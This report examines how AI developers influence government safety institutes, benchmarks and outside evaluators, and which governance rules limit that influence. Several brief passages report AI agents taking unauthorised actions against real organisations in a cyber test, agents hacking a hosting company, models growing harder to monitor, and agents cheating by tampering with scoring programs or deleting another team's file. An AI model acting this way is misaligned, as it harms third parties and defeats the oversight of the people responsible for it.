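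For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then it had evaluated more than 30 models. The trends report included the finding that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they had tried, which was unwelcome for the whole industry.

AISI has since been blunter, publishing an account in August 2026 of a cybersecurity test in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the agents ran on versions of Anthropic and OpenAI models that customers could not buy. AISI named both models, which is harder for a tester that needs those companies' cooperation than criticising the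 industry in general. But the incident was also a failure of AISI's own test, so it would have been hard for AISI to keep it quiet.

AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister about their concerns in November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. In December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which found that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee. An institute that had lost its independence would be unlikely to publish that finding, although neither the letter nor the December publication singles out one company as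 the problem.

### Losing access in September 2026

AISI's access proved fragile soon after it published its August account of the unauthorised actions. In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision nonetheless caused concern inside the government and AISI.

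AISI had named an Anthropic model in an embarrassing report only weeks before, but the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was punishing the institute, as someone who distrusts voluntary testing might suspect. AISI had also named an OpenAI model in that report, and OpenAI still submitted its next model, although Anthropic's model took most of the unauthorised actions.

Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The administration changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days.

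The interruption was short, but it lasted more than twice as long as AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before launch. It also showed that AISI can need permission from both the developer and the developer's government. A British law requiring companies to submit their models might strengthen AISI's position with developers, but the companies would face conflicting demands if Washington told them to refuse.

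### CAISI's changing role

CAISI has changed its name, mission and leadership repeatedly. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It therefore both serves developers and evaluates them, a little like the Queensland commission that investigated the police while helping to manage them. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

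CAISI's directors have not lasted long. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired one director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

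Meanwhile, control was moving toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees might alter or play down findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that moving closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

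CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased advanced models. Without the reports, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI is finding serious problems or whether developers are fixing them.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, created a separate process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing those models with other trusted partners. NIST is only one of the bodies the responsible agencies consult.

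The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month Trump asked leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how his administration would check on them.

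The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that voluntary testing leaves gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a qualifying model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. It lists a bill that would require testing before release for some models, but as of July no federal law did so. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The European Commission, by contrast, can run its own evaluations.

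The US government can put strong pressure on developers even without a testing law. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Washington's request to keep models from AISI also appears to have had an effect. Developers may therefore have less freedom to refuse the US government than the word "voluntary" suggests. But this pressure depends on what the president wants, and it gives the public no right to see test results.

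The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge who meets it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. The centres would give a second opinion on the NSA's judgment, but they would still need developers to hand over their models.

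### The consortium

The US institute also gave developers a formal role in designing its methods. In February 2024 the Commerce Department launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium, whose more than 200 members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, along with universities and civil society groups. Members signed research agreements with NIST and worked on guidance for testing models' abilities and safeguards, managing risks and labelling AI-generated content.

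The consortium had no power to make a developer submit a model or to decide whether one was safe to release. It did influence how models are tested, which can matter a great deal, because if developers persuade other members that an ability is too hard to measure, there may be no test for it. But with over 200 members, it is harder for any one company to do this unnoticed than in a private agreement with the institute.

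The government changed the consortium's direction more visibly than any company did. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a new agreement without the earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Neither the 2026 executive order nor NIST's announcement of its latest testing agreements gives the consortium a role, and it is unclear how active the consortium still is.

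Scale AI, a company that has sold training data to AI developers, announced that it would be the US institute's first outside evaluator and that the two would develop tests together. Developers could take the tests voluntarily and share the results with safety institutes "if desired". A developer could therefore withhold a bad score, which would make the scores that governments saw look better than the full set.

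### Staff who move between institutes and companies

Both institutes have hired from the companies they test. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, and Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before becoming its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic in 2025.

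Institute staff who used to work for AI companies know how those companies train and test their models, so they may notice when a developer's account leaves something out. The institutes would struggle to find that knowledge elsewhere. Unlike police investigators on loan, these staff work for the institute and have no guaranteed job to return to. They may still hope for one, especially since AISI pays less than private companies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

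US law deals with the clearest conflicts of interest. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, generally bars federal employees from working on a matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Under a separate ethics rule, employees who worked for a company within the past year should normally stay out of a case involving that company if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency approves. In Britain, civil servants must declare relevant interests, and some need permission before taking a job in industry.

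These rules work best on conflicts of interest that come from money or recent jobs. They do much less about a tester who left a developer two years ago, owns no shares and still trusts former colleagues' judgment. Strict recusal could also leave an institute without its best expert on a particular model, because few people have this experience. Publishing how many testers recused themselves, and from which company's models, would show how often recusal takes testers off an evaluation, without naming anyone.

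### How much the dependence matters

Dependence could weaken an institute's findings without any developer making a threat. Suppose that publishing a critical finding is worth $v$ to the public, that it would lead the developer to withdraw with probability $q$, and that losing access would cost $L$. An institute that cares only about the public should then publish when

$$v > qL.$$

If future access is very valuable, even an honest institute may hold back a minor finding about one company. It would still publish a serious one, and it could criticise the industry as a whole at little risk because no single developer would have a special reason to withdraw access. Most of AISI's critical findings have been about the industry in general, which is consistent with this reasoning. But they could also be general because all developers share the problems, or because the details would help attackers.

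Developers also lose something by withdrawing, because AISI and CAISI give them skilled testing, information only governments have about security threats, and an outside check they can cite. OpenAI has asked US policymakers for more money and support for CAISI. A company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to do that, though it might prefer voluntary testing to binding regulation.

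The institutes need no permission to test models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute compared the cybersecurity skills of leading downloadable and closed models, and found that recent downloadable models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In September 2025, CAISI published a highly critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These tests have no pre-release deadline, and the developer cannot withdraw from them. If an institute were consistently harsher about downloadable models than about closed ones with similar flaws, that would be evidence that its dependence on developers was softening its reports on closed models. The comparison would have to allow for politics, since many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

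Outsiders may have the least access to the strongest models. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Outsiders need permission to examine such models. Companies sometimes grant it, and some of CAISI's evaluations covered unreleased models. But staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

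Pre-deployment testing is poorly suited to models used only inside the company, because the developer's plan to share a model determines when testing starts. The 30-day window in the US order comes before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners, so a company that never planned to share its model could use it for years without the window opening. Such internal use can matter a great deal. In the letter quoted in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI's directors wrote that companies are already using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development.

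## Evaluation consortia and benchmarks that developers join or fund

Developers influence government tests mainly by controlling access to models, but they influence private benchmarks in other ways. They help design the AILuminate safety benchmark, and one of them paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. On the ranking site Chatbot Arena, they can test many versions of a model before publishing one. The organizations that run these benchmarks cannot punish a developer, but a good score is valuable advertising, so developers have reason to care what the tests measure.

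### AILuminate: developers in the working groups

AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a prompt designed to elicit one. Its publisher, MLCommons, is a non-profit association that grew out of a project to compare the speed of AI systems. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group open to anyone built version 1.0. The group made its design decisions, including which hazards to test, by consensus, so there are no vote records like New York's.

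Large developers took part but were not a majority. Of the paper's 22 main authors, four worked for NVIDIA, Meta or Google DeepMind and five for MLCommons itself. One of the three chairs came from Google and the other two from universities. The paper lists no authors from OpenAI or Anthropic, although the benchmark tests their models. People who did not join had less chance to object than at JTC 21 because there was no public comment period.

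The group chose 12 hazards, including violent crime, weapons, suicide, privacy and unqualified professional advice. Under its definitions, a chatbot's medical or legal advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. That rule is easy to apply consistently, but it also lets a developer improve its grade by adding a disclaimer. The paper doesn't record who proposed the rule.

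MLCommons bought the prompts from three outside suppliers and divided them at random into two sets of 12,000. Developers can practise on one set, while the other is kept secret and used for grading. A group of AI models judges the answers, and MLCommons doesn't disclose which models they are, so that nobody can build a filter tailored to them. A model that runs on its developer's own servers has to receive the hidden prompts there, which could expose them. MLCommons holds prompts in reserve to replace any that leak. It also forbids developers to tune a model to refuse the tested topics and can ban those that do, though it relies partly on developers' own declarations.

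The grade depends on the share of answers that break the rules.

| Grade | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate |
| Good | between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

The reference rate is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download. If that rate is 2%, a chatbot that gives harmful answers to 2.9% of the prompts is graded "Good". If the small models improve and the rate falls to 1%, the same chatbot becomes "Fair". Apart from "Excellent", which no tested system had achieved, the grades therefore measure how a chatbot compares with other products, not whether it is safe enough.

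MLCommons publishes the grades of named models on its website, where it can correct them, rather than in the paper. It chose to test models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest, and sponsors could choose to be included. A sponsor that expected a bad grade could presumably stay out, but those four companies could not.

Even a high grade reflects only how a model answers single questions in English from people with little skill at evading safeguards. In a side study, the company PRISM Eval adjusted its prompts to the model under attack and raised the prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The automatic judges also tend to mark safe answers as harmful. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

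### FrontierMath: the developer that owned the problems

FrontierMath consists of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a contributor to the benchmark's hardest tier, explains that each answer in that tier must be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more. A computer can mark such answers, so a funder has little room to influence the marking. A funder would gain a much bigger advantage from seeing the problems in advance.

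Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing the funding without OpenAI's permission, which came only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model with a record score on the benchmark. Epoch then disclosed the funding but still didn't explain how much of the benchmark OpenAI could see.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published after complaints from contributors and researchers, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for those to 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could publish any model's score but needed written permission to share the problems with other developers. Many of the mathematicians had not known about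 OpenAI's role. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch was at fault for not telling them that much.

OpenAI denied using the FrontierMath problems to develop o3. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* includes Epoch's statement that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. A reader replied, "Get that agreement in writing." Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but he said in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch could not vouch for it until it tested the model on the held-out set.

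A held-out set can reveal memorisation because a model that has memorised solutions should do better on the 250 problems whose solutions its developer holds than on the other 50. But 50 problems are too few to distinguish a small difference from chance. If a model solves 25% of the 250, its score on the held-out set would have to fall to about 12% for the gap to be statistically significant by the usual test. OpenAI also has the 50 questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them, though nobody has shown that it did.

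Even without training on the solutions, a company could benefit by using the problems to decide which of several experimental models to develop further, and its competitors could not do the same.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. It has also run at least one later test under stricter conditions. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff entered the problems into the system and collected the answers, and that the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems in the hardest tier. The blind procedure protects against leaks, but the score isn't comparable with others because the system had no limit on computation.

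### Chatbot Arena: many entries, one published score

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, the chance that model $A$ beats model $B$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

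Developers can also enter unreleased models under false names and see the results privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice by combining data from about 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found 27 private variants from the first three months of 2025 that they attributed to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate ranking for images. They found none from academic laboratories. The abstract of the later conference version attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider".

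Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and say they became interested when one of their models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. The site's operators were not neutral either, since they had a reputation to defend.

Trying many variants can raise the published score even if they are all equally good. Suppose each has the same true score $s$, and its measured score is

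$$s+\varepsilon_i,$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. One variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than $2\sigma$ too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is $1-0.977^{27}$, or about 46%. The expected score of the best one is

$$s+e_n\sigma,$$

where $e_n$ depends only on the number of variants $n$.

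| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.00σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the error in a score, is about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead implies winning only 53% of contests, but it could move a model up several places.

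LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. That is correct, but a developer exploits random differences by choosing the highest score. LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which could be consistent with the larger estimate because random variation in scores ($\sigma$) shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena was right to dismiss the paper's most dramatic number, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants. It came from a simulation that depended on an assumed spread of scores, and another passage in the paper gives a gain of only about 50 points from 20 variants.

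LMArena also argued that selecting a better model benefits everyone, and real variants do differ in quality. In another test by Singh and colleagues, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. If true differences between variants are as large as the measurement errors, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real. But the winner is better at pleasing the site's visitors, and may not be better at anything else.

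A further problem with Llama 4 was that the ranked model differed from the version people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the downloadable version. Collecting more votes on the customised model would not have corrected the problem.

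The site, now called Arena, still lets developers test several variants privately. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a developer can withdraw an unreleased model but cannot stop the test of a public one. If a model was tested privately, its score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. These new votes have no selection bias, so using only them would remove the original bias from the score. If the site instead combined 2,000 private votes with 2,000 new ones, about half of that bias would remain.

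Developers also receive the conversations from tests of their unreleased models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%. In their experiment, training a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that the data help on that style of test, but not how much any developer gained on the Arena itself.

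LMArena says that every developer may use the private tests, and that large companies enter more models because they build more. Although the rule is formally neutral, it favours developers that can afford to train 27 variants. This is a little like the choice of panel in Los Angeles, which most helped officers whose lawyers knew the examiners.

### Outside evaluators and their rules

Only developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on safety testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessors to confirm the developer's own results, test them with different methods, or supply missing expertise. The developer's staff do the main assessment, and outsiders join "where appropriate". Advice like this can spread good practice quickly because the companies that must follow it wrote it, but those companies can't settle when outside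 assessment should be compulsory, since they would be deciding how much scrutiny they face.

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outside evaluators more work amid doubts about the field's independence. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, is a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and whether they behave safely. It does not accept payment from developers for independent assessments, but it does accept free use of their models.

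METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access. Free access is less tempting than cash because an evaluator can use it only to run models. But an evaluator that needs this much for one investigation would struggle to do without the developer's goodwill.

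OpenAI set the period under investigation, and OpenAI's response to the incident was out of scope. But when METR complained in draft reports that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied a fuller set of records. Showing OpenAI the drafts therefore improved the evidence. OpenAI could also redact the report. Readers can't see what it removed, but METR stated at the top that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

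GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making this kind of inside access continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Continuous access would help evaluators assess models that a company uses only internally. It would also put them in daily contact with the people they assess, which is how Kwak expects regulators to absorb an industry's outlook.

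The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1. The standard says that a developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and provides a checklist. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a hostile but detailed critique, identifies several gaps:

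- The checklist asks whether staff currently work for the developer or a competitor, but not whether they recently did or are discussing a job.
- A competitor's stake in the evaluator requires disclosure, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor to control the evaluator.
- Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The standard doesn't deal with the fear of losing future access.

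Some of these gaps have already mattered. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job at the company, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organisations. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure page for this, so METR apparently disclosed more than the checklist required. In the same month, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Neither case proves that anyone changed a finding, but readers would want to know about both.

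AEF-1 could copy stricter rules used in science and medicine. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Two American heart associations let panel members with ties to a relevant company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Evaluators that refuse developers' money also need to choose other funders. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. A donor with strong views about AI risk could bias an evaluator towards harsher findings, while one with shares in an AI company might bias it towards milder ones.

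### Gray Swan and the cheating test

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of safety tests in December 2026. One test measures how often AI agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

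OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the one between Astra and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, could easily be. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest cheating rates.

According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, keep the questions private, test each new release and publish every result. Publishing everything prevents the kind of selection that Chatbot Arena allows, provided developers can't privately test several versions first. The tracker links to an independence policy, but its main page does not list who pays the company. This matters because AI developers are natural customers for a security firm, and a firm that sold services to some of them would have a reason to judge those customers leniently.

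Two entries in the tracker's list of changes also need more explanation. One adds a credit to Meta on the cheating test, but that entry doesn't describe what Meta contributed. If Meta supplied scenarios, it may know more about the test than its competitors do. The other reports results for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan appears to be scoring its own model alongside other companies'. A list of customers, with each developer's contribution to each test, would let readers check whether developers that pay or contribute get better scores.

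### What developers gave and what they got

| Body | What developers supplied | What they gained or could gain |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | staff time and models to test | a say in what counts as a hazard |
| FrontierMath | money and technical advice | exclusive access to most solutions |
| Chatbot Arena | models for visitors to use | repeated attempts and visitors' prompts |
| METR's OpenAI investigation | office access, records and free model use | control over scope and redactions |

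These benchmarks would be worse without the developers. Epoch says that building an evaluation as large as FrontierMath takes substantial resources, and that industry sponsors give a benchmark more impact. It approached several potential funders before settling on OpenAI. A test that developers ignore may also do little to improve models. AILuminate's practice prompts, for example, are useful only if engineers run them and fix the problems they find.

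But the developers often got more than their contributions required. OpenAI agreed to do without the solutions to 50 problems, which suggests it might have funded the rest on similar terms. Chatbot Arena could offer private tests and still publish the scores of every variant afterwards, as Singh and colleagues recommend. Some developers might then test fewer variants, which would give the site less early access to new models but make its rankings more reliable. AILuminate's exchange is easier to defend because its hazard definitions are public, so outsiders can criticize any bias in them. It is much harder for outsiders to detect whether a developer knew test questions in advance.

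Two proposals would let developers fund evaluators with less influence over them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, initially through the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, but if the companies ran the fund together, they could still refuse to fund evaluators they all disliked. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, recommends that every evaluator have several funders and that AI companies hold no board seats. It also suggests that companies give their internal tests to outsiders, who would run them on many developers' models. This would use the companies' best test questions, but each company would know its own test in advance, so the outsiders should leave its models out of that test's ranking.

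## What carries over from police boards, and which rules limit developer control

Police boards mostly judge past acts, while AI bodies mostly write general rules or measure products. Developers also compete with one another, can withhold a model from testers or from a market, and employ many of the people who understand the technology best. These differences make a developer's seat safer than a police officer's in some ways and riskier in others.

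### Writing rules is different from judging a colleague

The police designees on New York's panels knew that a finding could end an officer's career. An engineer who helps draft a record-keeping requirement isn't judging a colleague, so sympathy, a common source of leniency, is weaker. But a lenient clause in a standard affects every product it covers until someone revises it, while a lenient vote on a complaints panel affects only one case. The engineer's employer will also have to follow the clause, which gives the engineer a more direct stake than an officer has in a complaint against a stranger.

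Openness can offset much of this risk. Outsiders can object to a draft standard before it takes effect, and they can do so more effectively if they know who wanted which wording. JTC 21 does not reveal this. Outsiders can also repeat a test on the same version of a model, whereas nobody can rerun a street stop. It is therefore fairly safe for developers to help design a test if others can run it too, but it is much harder to notice when developers have persuaded everyone not to write one.

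Competition gives AI bodies a protection that police boards lack. If Google's engineers propose a requirement that favors Google, OpenAI's engineers have a reason to point out the bias. But this works only where the companies' interests differ, such as on how to treat downloadable models. They would probably all vote for a cheaper compulsory test, because it would save them money. Rivalry is also a danger when a body judges a particular model, because a competitor may be too harsh and could learn trade secrets from the file. A developer's seat is therefore easier to justify on a committee that writes general rules than on a panel that grades one company's product.

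Unlike a police department, a developer can refuse to take part or launch its product elsewhere, whether or not it has a seat. The threat of doing so makes a seat riskier, because other members may give way to a developer's objection even when they have the votes to overrule it. Most of the leading Western developers signed the European code of practice without having votes, which suggests that regulators need not offer votes to get cooperation.

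### What experts feared in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts how companies might capture US policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, research and civil society, and did not approach anyone then working for a model developer. They defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, they did not make intent a separate condition.

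Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy at the time, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Fewer shared the classic worry that large companies would seek heavy regulation to keep out competitors. As Carpenter and Moss would predict, the public interest was hard to define. Interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, and only preventing harm had broad support.

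| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

None of these channels requires a vote or even a seat, so a rule about who may vote would leave most of them open. The counts measure how often experts considered a channel relevant, not how well it worked. The researchers also showed interviewees a list of possible channels first, which probably made the interviewees more likely to mention those channels.

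Newer work disagrees about whether the AI industry is especially prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that it is, because innovation is fast and companies have superior information and concentrated resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more skeptical, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who would have their own reasons to influence a central regulator. If so, members from outside the AI industry won't necessarily be neutral, which is a good argument for limiting every interest group's share of seats, not just the developers'.

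### How scarce outside expertise still is

The case for giving developers a seat depends heavily on whether anyone else knows enough to evaluate AI. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A university laboratory can examine a downloadable model's inner workings, remove its safeguards and practise testing it, so outsiders can learn to test AI on nearly current technology.

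But the three-month gap measures only what models can do. Developers still have inside information about their newest models, though their staff could provide it as witnesses or in documents without having a vote.

Independent experts may now be harder to find than capable models to study. Von Knebel notes in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues add in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that many experts own shares in the leading companies, so excluding all shareholders might leave too few auditors. They suggest training academics, who already have many of the necessary skills and could use the income. Training them would take time, but it would do more for independence than repeatedly recruiting the same experts from developers.

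### A third of the seats

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write national standards in the United States. Its historical criterion for balance is that no single interest group makes up more than a third of a body that writes safety standards (ANSI, 2025). A body that exceeds this limit must look for members from other groups, though ANSI can also approve a different formula. ANSI (2021) warned that its reviewers might ask for evidence of the search.

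Under its *ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025), UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), a large standards organisation, bars any group from making up more than half of the members and "strives" for a limit of 33%.

How much power a third of the seats brings depends on the voting rule. In ANSI's example, a majority of members must return a ballot, and two-thirds of those who vote for or against must approve. Abstentions count towards the first requirement but not the second. If $v$ members vote for or against, opponents can block a standard when their number exceeds

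$$\frac{v}{3}.$$

On a body of 12 members, this works out as follows.

| Votes for or against | Votes needed to approve | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 11 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

If everyone votes, four developers need one ally to block a standard. If one other member abstains, they can block it alone. In the last row, where one member abstains and five return no ballot, the four developers could approve a standard without any other member's support. This is an extreme case, since ANSI requires that every member get a chance to vote, but members whose employers don't pay for their time are probably the most likely to miss a ballot.

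Requiring eight votes in favour regardless of turnout would stop four members from passing a standard alone. But every absence would then have the same effect as a vote against. If weak or missing rules are the main danger, as most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought, the power to block deserves more attention than the power to approve. UL's limit allows developers six of the 12 seats, which would be enough to block anything they agreed to oppose.

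ANSI also normally classifies consultants by the interests of the employer or sponsor they represent, and it requires members to disclose outside funding. Anyone with a direct interest can ask for each member's name, affiliation and interest group. These rules would settle much of the argument about consultants on JTC 21. But ANSI tests whether one group dominated a standard only if someone complains in writing. Its requirements also aren't evidence that balanced committees write better standards.

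### Two accountants out of five

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The law, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*, requires that "two members, and only 2 members" of the five be current or former certified public accountants. Clayton (2017), in *James R. Doty, Chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, Agrees*, confirms that the other three must not be accountants. The rule guarantees the board some accounting expertise but keeps accountants in the minority. All five members serve full time, so none can still work for an audit firm.

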